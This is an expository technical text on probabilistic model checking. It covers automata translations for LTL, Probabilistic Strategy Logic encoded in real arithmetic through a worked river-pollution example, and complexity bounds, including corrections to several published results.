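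In the classic translation, each exponential comes from a separate step. The first builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton whose states record which parts of the formula should be true, so a formula with n parts can produce about 2ⁿ states. The second makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all the states the nondeterministic automaton could be in, which adds another exponential.

Newer translations avoid the intermediate automaton. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) splits a formula's set of runs into simpler sets whose automata are easy to construct, then combines those automata. *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman, 2024) extends this approach to formulas that can also refer to the past. The resulting automata can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and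 no translation to deterministic Rabin automata can avoid this in the worst case.

Many formulas need far fewer states, as the four-state automaton above shows. Formulas need more when the automaton must keep track of many past letters. Suppose the goal is that the river eventually becomes low and was high exactly k steps before it first does. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of which of the last k letters were high, because the river might become low at the next step. It therefore needs at least 2ᵏ states, or 1,024 for k = 10.

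*Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (Baier, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of property to show the advantage of unambiguous automata. Such an automaton can choose one high reading and check that the first low reading comes exactly k steps later. At most one choice can be right for each run, because a run has only one first low reading. The automaton needs only k + 2 states, or 12 for k = 10.

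### Counting with unambiguous automata

An unambiguous automaton still needs modified equations, because the rows of its product may sum to more or less than 1. In one example, Baier, Kiefer and colleagues use a random sequence that starts with an a, after which each letter is a or b with probability 1/2. The automaton chooses at the start whether the opening block of a's has even or odd length. The length is even with probability 1/3 and odd with probability 2/3. Neither value is 1, even though the automaton accepts with probability 1. For an accepting component, the algorithm therefore requires a suitable group of values to sum to 1, here 1/3 + 2/3, instead of setting each value to 1.

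The algorithm runs in polynomial time. Earlier papers claimed a polynomial-time method for unambiguous automata in general, but Baier, Kiefer and colleagues report that those papers shared a fundamental error.

They tested their method on a communication protocol with 29,358 states. One property was that the sender had retransmitted a message exactly k steps before an acknowledgement. The table compares it with the standard deterministic method in the model checker PRISM:

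| k | Deterministic automaton | Time | Unambiguous automaton | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 513 states | 0.6 s | 10 states | 0.3 s |
| 14 | 32,769 states | 4.2 s | 16 states | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 131,073 states | failed | 18 states | 0.3 s |
| 48 | not available | not available | 50 states | 0.8 s |

The unambiguous method isn't always faster. In a variant where the automaton has to check the property repeatedly, it took 6.8 seconds for k = 14, mostly to analyse the components, while the standard method took 4.9 seconds.

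Unambiguous automata also give a better theoretical bound. LTL formulas have unambiguous automata of singly exponential size, and algorithms for linear equations need very little memory compared with the size of the system they solve. An algorithm can therefore compute the acceptance probability using memory polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the chain, if it recomputes parts of the product when needed instead of storing all of it. This is essentially the best possible, because the problem is PSPACE-complete for Markov chains.

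*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) contrasts this with MDPs, for which the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. An algorithm can therefore avoid the second exponential when every strategy is fixed, but not when a decision-maker still has choices. Uncertain probabilities also make the problem harder. Berthon and colleagues note that if each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval, LTL checking is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and is PSPACE-hard.

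### Other automata with limited choices

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata, the partly deterministic kind that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced, are still used, for example to plan movements in *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020). Such an automaton can be nondeterministic at first, but all its accepting states lie in a deterministic part that it can't leave. For F G high, it can stay in its first part for any number of steps and then move to the deterministic part, which requires the water to stay high.

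Treating the move as a decision works for this goal because the decision-maker can wait until the chain has entered a bottom component, then move if all the component's states are high. Waiting does not lower the probability of success, and by then the component determines the right choice. The earlier automaton for X X high ∨ X X ¬high is also limit-deterministic, but it forces an immediate choice and gives 0.6875 instead of 1. Limit-deterministic automata must therefore meet further conditions to guarantee correct probabilities.

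In a good-for-games automaton, a rule based only on the letters read so far can make every choice correctly. Such automata work for Markov chains and MDPs, but early constructions from LTL produced automata even larger than the deterministic ones. Li, Paul and colleagues still found a way to benefit from them in *Accelerating Markov Chain Model Checking*. Given a deterministic Büchi automaton, their method first swaps the acceptance condition so that the automaton accepts exactly the runs it used to reject. An existing polynomial-time algorithm then finds the smallest good-for-games automaton for those runs. Finally, the method makes the remaining choices at random and swaps the acceptance condition back.

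The random choices don't change the computed probability, because the final automaton accepts each run with probability 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore an ordinary Markov chain, and the original linear equations apply. Li and colleagues also extend the method to unambiguous automata, and for one family of these it makes the automaton exponentially smaller.

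Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork replace the single automaton with a family of small ones that read finite words. A leading automaton follows the run, and for each of its states, a separate progress automaton checks patterns that could repeat forever. The algorithm finds the bottom components of the product of the chain and the leading automaton. To test each component, it takes any one of the component's states, combines it with the matching progress automaton, and searches the result for a rejecting bottom component.

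If all the automata in the family are deterministic, this takes polynomial time, and the family can be exponentially smaller than a Rabin automaton. Translating an LTL formula into such a family can still cause a doubly exponential increase in size. Allowing unambiguous automata reduces the increase to a single exponential, but the polynomial-time algorithm then works only if the leading automaton remains deterministic. The complexity of the general case is open.

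## How is the check carried out when the strategies are unknown?

The method for computing an LTL probability needs numbers for the transition probabilities. A sentence such as ∃x₁ ∀x₂. P[x₁, x₂](¬low U (high ∧ X high)) ≥ 0.5 doesn't supply any, because it ranges over all the strategies of both companies. There are infinitely many, so an algorithm can't try them one at a time. But a memoryless strategy is a finite list of probabilities. Replacing each of these with a variable turns the transition probabilities into polynomials and the whole sentence into a statement about real numbers.

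Such statements can be written in real arithmetic, the first-order logic of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. For example, the sentence ∀a. (a ≥ 0 → ∃b. b × b = a) means that every non-negative number has a square root. An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of real arithmetic is true. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* therefore translates each PSL sentence, for a given system and state, into a sentence of real arithmetic that is true exactly when the original is true in that state.

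### Strategies as lists of variables

For each strategy variable x, state v and action a, the translation introduces a real variable r(x, v, a), which stands for the probability that strategy x plays action a in state v. The quantifier "for some strategy x" becomes "for some values of all the variables r(x, v, a)", together with a condition Dist(x) that makes these values a strategy:

- r(x, v, a) ≥ 0 for every state v and action a, and
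- in each state v, the values r(x, v, a) sum to 1 over all actions a.

The formula ∃x.φ becomes ∃r. (Dist(x) ∧ Φ), where r stands for the whole list of variables and Φ is the translation of φ. Similarly, ∀x.φ becomes ∀r. (Dist(x) → Φ). Without the condition Dist(x), Φ would also have to hold for lists that aren't strategies, such as treating with probability 4 and discharging with probability −3.

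The river has three states and two actions, so each strategy needs six variables. Half of them are redundant, since the probability of discharging is 1 minus the probability of treating. Let x_n, x_h and x_l be the first company's probabilities of treating in normal, high and low water, and let y_n, y_h and y_l be the second company's. Two combinations of these come up repeatedly:

m = (x_n + y_n)/2, the probability that normal water becomes high, and

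s = 0.75(x_h + y_h) − 0.5 · x_h · y_h, the probability that high water stays high.

### Truth values and arithmetic

The translation works through a PSL formula from the outside in and produces a separate formula Φ(φ, v) for each history formula φ and state v. An atomic proposition becomes "true" or "false" depending on the label of v. Negation and "or" carry over unchanged, so Φ(¬φ, v) is ¬Φ(φ, v).

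A comparison τ₁ ≤ τ₂ takes more work, because its terms may contain probabilities and inverses. Each subterm gets a real variable for its value, and a formula EQN_v(τ) contains the equations that these values must satisfy in state v. The variable for a sum must equal the sum of the variables for its parts, and the variables for τ and τ⁻¹ must multiply to 1. The comparison then becomes the statement that some values satisfy both EQN_v(τ₁) and EQN_v(τ₂), with the variable for τ₁ at most the variable for τ₂.

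For example, take the earlier conditional probability that normal water stays high for a second step, given that it is high after the first, and require it to be at least 0.7:

P[x₁, x₂](X (high ∧ X high)) × P[x₁, x₂](X high)⁻¹ ≥ 0.7.

The two probabilities are ms and m. The translation requires numbers c and d with m × c = 1, d = ms × c and d ≥ 0.7. If m is positive, then c = 1/m and d = s, so the condition is s ≥ 0.7. If m = 0, no number c satisfies m × c = 1, and the comparison is false. PSL also treats a comparison that involves division by zero as false, so the translation needs no special case.

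### Translating a probability

The remaining terms have the form P_β(ψ). The algorithm first builds a deterministic Rabin automaton for ψ. It can do this before it writes the sentence because the automaton depends only on ψ, not on any agent's strategy. If ψ contains history formulas with their own quantifiers or probabilities, the automaton treats the largest of these as atomic propositions.

The formula for P_β(ψ) then has three parts, which *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* calls Max, Prod and Rabin.

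**Max** records which of the nested history formulas are true in which states. This can depend on the strategies, so the algorithm can't work it out in advance. Real arithmetic has no true-or-false variables, so each such formula φ′ and state v has a numerical variable that must be positive if φ′ is true in v and zero or negative otherwise.

**Prod** defines the transition probabilities of the product chain. The probability of moving from (v, q) to (w, q′) is

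Σₐ δ(v, a)(w) · r(β(1), v, a₁) · … · r(β(n), v, aₙ)

if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the formulas that are true in v, and 0 otherwise. Here β(i) is the strategy variable bound to agent i. As in Fischer's version of the product, the automaton reads a label when the chain leaves the state, so a run from v starts with the automaton in its initial state.

**Rabin** contains the acceptance equations for the product chain. These equations are linear when the transition probabilities are known, but here they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, which makes them polynomial equations of higher degree.

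The river example shows why Max is necessary. Let B be the earlier formula P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.75, and consider P[x₁, x₂](X B) in normal water. At the next step the water is high or low. B is false in low water, because low water can't become high in one step. In high water, B is true exactly when s ≥ 0.75. The probability of X B is therefore m if s ≥ 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Suppose m = 0.5 and the second company discharges into high water. If the first company always treats high water, then s = 0.75 and the probability of X B is 0.5. If it treats high water with probability 0.99, then s is just under 0.743 and the probability of X B is 0.

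Before PSL, Baier and colleagues had translated strategies into real arithmetic, which they called "Tarski algebra", for Stochastic Game Logic with memoryless randomised strategies. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* changes this method by converting LTL goals into automata that read the truth values of subformulas, and by translating comparisons between arithmetic terms.

### Why the translation is correct

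Suppose that a valuation ν assigns a strategy to each strategy variable, and give each r(x, v, a) the probability that the strategy ν(x) plays a in v. Each level of the translation then preserves a property:

| Part of the translation | It is true exactly when |
|---|---|
| the formula for P_β(ψ) in state v | its variable equals the probability that a run from v satisfies ψ |
| EQN_v(τ) | the variable of every subterm of τ equals that subterm's value in v |
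| Φ(φ, v) | φ is true in v under ν |

The first row follows from the correctness of the product-chain method. It supplies the one missing case of the second row, where the term is a probability. The second row implies the third for comparisons, because comparing variables that can only take the true values of the terms is the same as comparing the terms. Boolean operators preserve the property in the third row. So do quantifiers, because the lists that satisfy Dist(x) correspond one-to-one to the memoryless strategies. A PSL sentence has no free strategy variables, so its translation is either true or false.

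The "exactly when" in the second row matters because the translation introduces its auxiliary variables with "there are values such that", which a negation further out turns into "for all values". If an auxiliary variable could take several values, a wrong one could make a false comparison true, and its negation would then be false when it should be true.

### The river in symbols

The product chain for ¬low U (high ∧ X high) is the one from the coin-tossing example, with symbols in place of numbers. If p_n and p_h are the acceptance probabilities from normal and high water, then

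p_n = m · p_h and p_h = s + (1 − s) · p_n.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p_n · (1 − m(1 − s)) = ms, so

p_n = ms / (1 − m(1 − s))

whenever the denominator is positive. Tossing coins gives m = 0.5 and s = 0.625, and the formula returns 5/13 as before. The low-water probabilities x_l and y_l don't appear, because the goal has already failed once the water is low.

The question about the first company has now become a question about four numbers between 0 and 1: are there x_n and x_h such that p_n ≥ 0.5 for all y_n and y_h? A general algorithm would eliminate the quantifiers mechanically, but here a short argument is enough. If m and s are positive, then

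1/p_n = 1 + (1 − m)/(ms),

which never increases when m or s grows. If m or s is 0, the goal has probability 0. So p_n never falls when m or s rises. Both m and s increase with each company's probability of treating, so the worst neighbour always discharges, and the first company's best reply is always to treat. This gives m = 0.5 and s = 0.75, and

p_n = 0.375 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.375 / 0.875 = 3/7,

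or about 0.429. The first company can guarantee 3/7 by treating, and it can guarantee no more, because a neighbour that always discharges keeps m at or below 0.5 and s at or below 0.75. The earlier bound of 0.375 was lower because it left out returns to normal water. The sentence with the bound 0.5 is false.

Together, the companies can guarantee 1 by always treating, which gives m = s = 1. They don't need to treat high water every time, because the formula still gives s/s = 1 when m = 1 and s is positive. The river then never becomes low, and each visit to high water gives it another chance to stay there.

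Eliminating only the second company's variables produces a description of every strategy that works. For the bound 0.4 against a neighbour that always discharges, the condition p_n ≥ 0.4 simplifies to

x_n(8 + 9x_h) ≥ 16.

A company that always treats normal water can therefore discharge into high water up to one time in nine. If it always treats high water, it must treat normal water with probability at least 16/17. The values a solver finds for the outermost existential variables likewise define a strategy.

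### When a probability drops to zero

The formula for p_n fails only when both companies always treat normal water and always discharge into high water, because then m = 1, s = 0 and the denominator is 0. The river alternates between normal and high forever, so the true probability is 0. But the equation p_n · (1 − m(1 − s)) = ms becomes p_n · 0 = 0, which holds for every p_n. If this equation were the whole translation, the sentence "some pair of strategies achieves the goal with probability 1" could be true because of a pair that never achieves it.

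Clearing denominators in the inequality leads to the same problem. Where the formula is valid, p_n ≥ 0.5 is equivalent to m(1 + s) ≥ 1. The alternating strategies satisfy the latter because they give m(1 + s) = 1, even though they reach the goal with probability 0.

Another example shows that a cleverer formula can't remove the problem. Suppose that both companies toss coins in normal and high water and treat low water with probability ε. Low water then becomes normal with probability 0.5ε + 0.5ε². For any positive ε, the river always leaves low water eventually, although with ε = 0.001 this takes about 2,000 steps on average. All three states then form one bottom component, and G F high has probability 1. If ε = 0, the river is certain to reach low water and then stays there, so the probability is 0. A quotient of polynomials in ε that equals 1 for every positive ε can't equal 0 at ε = 0,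 so the translation has to check whether ε is positive.

Berthon and colleagues note the same effect in systems with uncertain transition probabilities, where an edge of the graph disappears if its probability becomes 0. They don't need a separate check because the algorithms they build on already account for it.

One solution is to split the sentence into cases, one for each combination of the strategies' supports. The support of a memoryless strategy lists the actions that have positive probability in each state. A transition of the chain is possible exactly when some joint action in the support makes it possible, because the probabilities being added are never negative and so can't cancel. The supports therefore determine the chain's graph, and in each case the algorithm can find the bottom components in advance and write the correct equations.

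In each river state, a company can always treat, always discharge or mix the two, so a profile has 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of supports. Many of them give the same graph. From each state the river may be certain to do one thing, certain to do the other, or able to do both, which leaves 27 graphs. For a particular goal there may be fewer cases still. Let u be the probability that low water becomes normal. For G F high from normal water, five cases cover all 27 graphs:

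| Case | Probability of G F high |
|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0 |
| m = 1 | 1 |
| 0 < m < 1 and u > 0 | 1 |
| 0 < m < 1, u = 0 and s < 1 | 0 |
| 0 < m < 1, u = 0 and s = 1 | m |

In the last case, both high and low water are permanent, so the outcome depends on the first step. The table also shows that the first company alone can guarantee G F high with probability 1. It only has to treat normal and low water with positive probability, since m and u are then positive whatever its neighbour does.

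Mu and colleagues avoid listing the supports by describing the graph inside the sentence. They use the fact that a state v can reach a state w exactly when w belongs to every set that contains v and that no transition leaves. They represent a set of states by giving each product state a real variable, and a state belongs to the set if its variable is not 0. The sentence can then quantify over all sets of states by quantifying over these variables.

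The test for an accepting bottom component uses reachability. A state v is in a bottom component if every state that v can reach can also reach v. The component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair (T, R), v can reach a product state whose automaton state is in R, and none whose automaton state is in T. In the example with ε, low water can't reach high water if ε = 0, because no transition leads from low water to another state. If ε is positive, such a transition exists and the test result changes.

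This adds a layer of quantifiers, because "every set" is a universal statement even if the original PSL formula only states that some strategy exists.

Mu and colleagues need this level of detail because their logic extends PSL with a term for how observable a behaviour ψ is. The term measures the probability, given that ψ holds, that a run looks different to an agent from every run that violates ψ. To compute it, they have to make a nondeterministic automaton deterministic, and one step of this construction depends on which nested formulas are true, so that step also takes place inside the sentence. The encoding is slightly inconsistent with the logic's definition. If ψ has probability 0, the encoding gives the term the value 1, whereas the definition makes every comparison containing such a term false.

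### Avoiding the cases by discounting

Brice and colleagues avoid both the case split and the extra universal quantifiers for reachability goals. They ask whether a team can reach a set of target states with probability strictly greater than t, whatever its opponent does. They aim for a sentence of moderate size that uses only existential quantifiers, since such sentences are easier to decide.

The opponent's strategy would normally need a universal quantifier. But once the team has fixed a memoryless strategy, the opponent's MDP has an optimal reply that plays one fixed action in each state. It is therefore enough to write one inequality for each state and each opponent action. If g(v) is the value claimed for state v, the basic inequality would be

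g(v) ≤ Σ_c σ(v)(c) · Σ_w δ(v, (c, b))(w) · g(w)

for every opponent action b, where σ(v)(c) is the probability that the team plays the joint action c. Target states have g = 1.

These inequalities alone allow the same spurious solutions as the averaging equations. A state that only leads back to itself gives g(v) ≤ g(v), which any value satisfies. Brice and colleagues therefore multiply the right-hand side by a discount factor λ, a new variable strictly between 0 and 1. The loop's inequality becomes g(v) ≤ λ · g(v), which forces g(v) to be 0. The alternating river is a loop of two steps, so its inequalities give g ≤ λ² · g, which rules out the spurious solution there too.

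With discounting, a run that reaches the target after k steps counts as λᵏ instead of 1, so the discounted value never exceeds the true probability. If the discounted value is above t, the true probability is too. In the other direction, Brice and colleagues prove that if any team strategy guarantees more than t, some memoryless one does. That strategy's discounted value approaches its true probability as λ approaches 1, so it is also above t once λ is close enough to 1.

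For the first company in the river, with "two highs in a row before any low" as the target, the largest discounted value from normal water is

0.375λ² / (1 − 0.125λ²).

This is about 0.419 for λ = 0.99 and 0.424 for λ = 0.995, and it tends to 3/7. The solver can show that the company can guarantee more than 0.42 by choosing λ = 0.995, but 0.99 isn't enough, so λ has to be a variable. No λ works for the bound t = 3/7, which is correct because the company can't guarantee strictly more than 3/7. Since no λ works, the method also can't confirm the non-strict statement "at least 3/7", even though it is true.

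The detour through discounting does not seem necessary, although Brice and colleagues say it is, because guessing which states can reach the target would put the problem in a larger complexity class. An existential sentence can encode the guess by giving each state a variable b with b(1 − b) = 0, so that b is 0 or 1. It can then check the guess by giving each state marked 1 a rank, with rank 0 only for targets, and requiring that every opponent action leaves a positive chance of moving to a marked state whose rank is at least 1 lower. Setting g to 0 in the unmarked states then rules out the false values without discounting. Discounting is still neater, because it needs only one extra variable.

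Neither device replaces the general translation, because both give only lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target. An equilibrium formula compares exact values, and a goal such as G F high depends on the whole infinite run.

### Restricting or extending the strategies

Many variations need only a change to the condition Dist(x). To make a strategy deterministic, *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* adds the condition Point(x), which requires that in every state v, some action a has r(x, v, a) = 1. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the other actions have probability 0.

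For an agent with partial observation, the condition Unify(x) expresses uniformity as the equations r(x, v, a) = r(x, w, a) for every action a and every two states v and w that the agent can't distinguish. Mu and colleagues get the same effect by indexing the variables by the agent's observation instead of the state. Indistinguishable states then share variables, so the sentence has fewer variables and needs no extra equations.

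These conditions can change the answer. Suppose that the two companies work together and want high water at the next step and non-high water at the step after, X (high ∧ X ¬high). From normal water this has probability m(1 − s). The second company sees the exact state, so its best strategy is to treat normal water and discharge into high water. If the first company has only the cheap sensor that detects low water, then Unify requires x_n = x_h. Writing x for this common value, the probability is

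0.5(1 + x)(1 − 0.75x),

which is largest at x = 1/6.

| Conditions on the first company | Its best strategy in normal and high water | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dist only | treat normal, discharge into high | 1 |
| Dist and Unify | treat both with probability 1/6 | 49/96, about 0.510 |
| Dist, Unify and Point | discharge into both | 0.5 |

With the bound 0.51, the sentence is true for the sensor-equipped company if it may randomise and false otherwise. Without the sensor problem, randomising would not help here.

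The same method works for strategies with bounded memory, but it needs more variables. For each pair of a state and a memory mode, *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024) uses one variable for the probability of each action and one for the probability of each next mode. A player with b modes, |S| states and |A| actions therefore needs |S| · b · (|A| + b) variables. A river company with three modes needs 3 × 3 × (2 + 3) = 45, compared with six for a memoryless strategy. Further formulas define each player's value and check whether a profile is an ε-equilibrium.

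Gerlach and colleagues use a similar encoding to prove their decidability result for HyperSt² with bounded memory. Their translation must also track which strategy each agent uses in each play. All these encodings require fixing the memory bound before the algorithm writes the sentence, since a strategy with unlimited memory would need infinitely many variables.

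## How hard is the model-checking problem?

An algorithm can decide every PSL sentence about memoryless strategies, because each one translates into a sentence of real arithmetic. No algorithm can do this when strategies have unlimited memory. Even for memoryless strategies, the algorithm may need an enormous amount of memory to run. Aminof and colleagues state that it needs at most exponential memory in the size of the system and triply exponential memory in the length of the formula. A triply exponential function grows like 2^(2^(2^n)), which is already about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3.

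### Where the three exponentials come from

In the bound for real arithmetic that Aminof and colleagues use, memory grows only logarithmically with the length of a sentence, but exponentially with its number of quantified variables. The number of variables therefore matters most. For an LTL goal of length n and a system with N states, it builds up like this:

| Step | Result | Exponentials in n so far |
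|---|---|---|
| Translate the goal into a nondeterministic automaton | about 2ⁿ automaton states | one |
| Make the automaton deterministic | up to 2^(2^O(n)) automaton states | two |
| Give each possible transition of the product chain a variable | about N² · 2^(2^O(n)) variables | two |
| Decide the sentence | memory exponential in the number of variables | three |

The product of the river and the four-state automaton has 12 pairs, so its transition probabilities need 144 variables. An automaton for the goal that the water was high exactly ten steps before it first becomes low needs at least 1,024 states. Its product with the river has at least 3,072 pairs, which require more than nine million variables.

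The number of variables is only polynomial in N, so the system adds a single exponential, which comes from the last step. The sentence may be exponentially long, for example if it lists every combination of supports, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of its length.

Nesting increases the number of variables, because the translation writes out an inner formula once for each system state. In the river example, a probability three levels deep appears 3 × 3 = 9 times. With nesting depth d, there are up to Nᵈ copies. This is exponential in the length of the formula, so it doesn't change the triply exponential total.

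If the goals are given as deterministic automata, as in Stochastic Game Logic, the first two steps are unnecessary. The Nᵈ copies remain, so the number of variables can still be exponential and the memory doubly exponential. Using automata therefore removes one exponential rather than two.

In vanilla PSL, a goal has only one temporal operator, and its automaton needs at most four states. The memory needed is then exponential in the size of the system and the formula, and doubly exponential only in d, so model checking vanilla PSL is in EXPSPACE for any fixed d. The formula for a Nash equilibrium has d = 1 if the agents' goals are vanilla, and the one for a subgame-perfect equilibrium has d = 2.

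### Is the bound for real arithmetic sound?

The last exponential rests on a result that Ben-Or, Kozen and Reif announced in *The complexity of elementary algebra and geometry* (1986), that exponential memory is enough to decide real arithmetic. Cordwell, Tan and Platzer (2021), in *A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm*, report that John Canny later found an error in the 1986 paper's analysis of the case with several variables. Kosaian, Tan and Platzer (2022), in *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*, describe the stated bounds as inaccurate. The error affects the estimate of the resources the algorithm needs, but not the correctness of its answers.

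Aminof and colleagues' theorem survives because James Renegar published a better algorithm in 1992. His bound counts blocks, which are unbroken runs of "for all" or of "there is". Take a sentence with m polynomial comparisons of degree at most D, and with ω blocks containing n₁, …, n_ω variables. Deciding it takes about

(mD)^(2^O(ω) · n₁ · … · n_ω)

steps. With enough processors working in parallel, the time falls to a polynomial in 2^ω · n₁ · … · n_ω · log(mD), apart from a small factor for the length of the coefficients. A single processor can reproduce a parallel computation using memory polynomial in the parallel running time. A sentence with V variables has at most V blocks, and the product of their lengths is at most 2^V. The memory is therefore at most exponential in V, as the theorem requires.

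Renegar's bound also gives a stronger theorem, that memory doubly exponential in the length of the formula is enough. For a fixed formula, the memory is polynomial in the size of the system. This is because a PSL translation has a huge number of variables but few quantifier blocks. Each quantifier or probability term in the formula adds only a constant number of blocks, so a formula of length ℓ gives O(ℓ) blocks, and the product of O(ℓ) doubly exponential block sizes is still doubly exponential. Aminof and colleagues do not get this stronger result because the bound they cite treats all quantifiers alike.

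### From real arithmetic back to PSL

Aminof and colleagues also give a reduction in the opposite direction. It turns any sentence of real arithmetic into a vanilla PSL sentence about a deterministic system with one agent. The difficulty is that a strategy consists of probabilities, while a variable in real arithmetic can take any real value. Their solution is to write each real number r as

r = 1/r₁ − 1/r₂, with r₁ and r₂ strictly between 0 and 1/2.

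This is always possible. If r ≥ 0, one can take r₁ = 1/(3 + r) and r₂ = 1/3. If r < 0, one can take r₁ = 1/3 and r₂ = 1/(3 − r).

The system has a starting state and, for each variable a of the sentence, two further states a⁺ and a⁻. Each of these has a proposition of the same name. From the start, the agent can move to any of the other states, where it then remains for ever, or it can wait. A strategy encodes r by moving to a⁺ with probability r₁, moving to a⁻ with probability r₂, and waiting with the remaining probability 1 − r₁ − r₂. Let P[a](ψ) be the probability of ψ when the agent uses strategy a. Then the term

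enc(a) = P[a](X a⁺)⁻¹ − P[a](X a⁻)⁻¹

has the value r. The translation makes two changes to the sentence:

1. It replaces each variable a in a polynomial by enc(a).
2. It replaces ∃a.φ by ∃a.(V(a) ∧ φ) and ∀a.φ by ∀a.(V(a) → φ), where V(a) requires both P[a](X a⁺) and P[a](X a⁻) to be positive.

Every strategy that satisfies V(a) encodes exactly one real number, and every real number is encoded by at least one such strategy. The truth of the translated formula depends only on which numbers the strategies encode. Quantifying over these strategies is therefore equivalent to quantifying over the real numbers, so the original sentence is true exactly when its translation is true.

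For example, the sentence ∀a. (a ≥ 0 → ∃b. b × b = a) needs five states. A strategy can encode a = 4 with r₁ = 1/7 and r₂ = 1/3, since 7 − 3 = 4, and it waits with probability 11/21. Another strategy can encode the matching b = 2 with r₁ = 1/5 and r₂ = 1/3, and it waits with probability 7/15.

Aminof and colleagues attach the positivity condition to each inequality instead of each quantifier, which gives wrong results under negation. For example, the sentence ∃a. ¬(a ≤ a) is false, but their version of it is true, because a strategy that never moves to a⁺ makes the condition false and the negation then makes the sentence true. Moving the condition to the quantifiers, as above, repairs the proof.

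A sentence with k variables needs only 2k + 1 states, and its length grows by a constant factor. Model checking even this small fragment of PSL is therefore at least as hard as deciding real arithmetic. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding real arithmetic takes at least exponential time even without multiplication, so model checking the fragment does too.

This reduction gives the only lower bound in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*. Yet Belardinelli and colleagues wrote in 2023, and again in 2024, that model checking for PSL is "3-EXPTIME-complete", meaning that it can be solved in triply exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* proves neither claim. The triply exponential time bound follows from the doubly exponential memory bound above, since an algorithm's running time is at most exponential in its memory. But a proof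 of the hardness claim would show that every problem solvable in triply exponential time can also be solved in doubly exponential memory, which would be a major result.

### PATL with deterministic strategies

PATL formulas are much easier to check because they compare one probability with a constant, and each coalition operator switches only once from "there is" to "for all". The smaller complexity classes NP, coNP and Δ₂ᴾ help measure how much easier. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle that solves any NP problem instantly.

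In 2023, Belardinelli and colleagues proved that PATL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete when agents observe only part of the state and the coalition uses deterministic memoryless strategies. Their algorithm starts with the innermost coalition operators. For each operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋈d ψ and each state, it works as follows:

1. Guess one action for each member of C in each group of states that the member can't tell apart.
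2. Remove the transitions that these actions rule out, and merge the other agents into one opponent. The result is an MDP.
3. Compute the lowest probability of ψ that the opponent can force, or the highest if the bound is ≤ or <, and compare it with d.

The guess is a short certificate, so this question is in NP. Once the algorithm knows the answer for an operator in every state, it treats that operator as an atomic proposition and moves on to the one enclosing it. The earlier formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.5 X (⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.75 X high) has two operators and the river model has three states, so the algorithm has to answer at most six such questions.

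For the MDP check, Belardinelli and colleagues cite an NP ∩ coNP bound from Chen and Lu, and they give the total complexity as polynomial time with an oracle for NP ∩ coNP. That class equals NP ∩ coNP, not Δ₂ᴾ. The theorem is still correct, because guessing the coalition's strategy and then solving the MDP in polynomial time by linear programming puts the whole problem in NP.

Earlier researchers had shown that model checking ATL with partial observation and memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-hard. The probabilistic problem is at least as hard, because a system without chance is a special case of a stochastic one, and "C can enforce ψ" can be written as "C can enforce ψ with probability at least 1".

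This hardness depends on partial observation. If the coalition sees the exact state and must play deterministically, its opponents can work out its action in advance, so the game becomes a turn-based one in which the coalition moves first at every step. Comparing the value of such a game with a constant is in NP ∩ coNP.

### PATL with randomised strategies

The guess-and-check method fails if the coalition may randomise, because there are infinitely many strategies to guess from, and the best one may use irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. Suppose the two companies start from normal water and want exactly two high steps followed by a non-high one, X (high ∧ X (high ∧ X ¬high)). If the first company has only the cheap sensor, it must treat normal and high water with the same probability. The coalition does best when the first company treats with probability (1 +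 √37)/9, or about 0.787, and its neighbour treats normal water and discharges into high water.

Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, therefore used real arithmetic for this case. They also studied PATL*, and some of their bounds need changing:

| Logic | Coalition's memoryless strategies | Published bounds | Corrected bounds |
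|---|---|---|---|
| PATL | deterministic | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | unchanged |
| PATL | randomised | Δ₂ᴾ-hard, in EXPTIME | in PSPACE |
| PATL* | deterministic | PSPACE-complete | complete for doubly exponential time |
| PATL* | randomised | open, conjectured to lie between PSPACE and doubly exponential time | at least as hard as any problem in doubly exponential time |

The proof for randomised PATL writes an "until" goal as a logical sentence about the agents' probabilities and the resulting values. As printed, the sentence fixes the values before the opponents choose. For example, suppose the water is normal and the companies treat it with probabilities x and y. Then ¬low U high has probability (x + y)/2. The printed sentence requires a single number that equals (x + y)/2 for every y, which is impossible, even though the first company can guarantee 0.5.

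The fix is to introduce the values after the opponents' choices and require every non-negative solution of the equations to meet the bound. For bounds such as ≥ 0.5, this also prevents spurious solutions from affecting the result, because the true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. Bounds such as ≤ 0.5 need one more block of quantifiers.

The sentence then has at most three quantifier blocks, however large the system is. With a fixed number of blocks, Renegar's algorithm runs in polynomial parallel time, so polynomial memory is enough. Model checking for randomised PATL is therefore in PSPACE, which is contained in EXPTIME. Belardinelli and colleagues had claimed PSPACE only for formulas whose coalitions contain all the agents or none of them.

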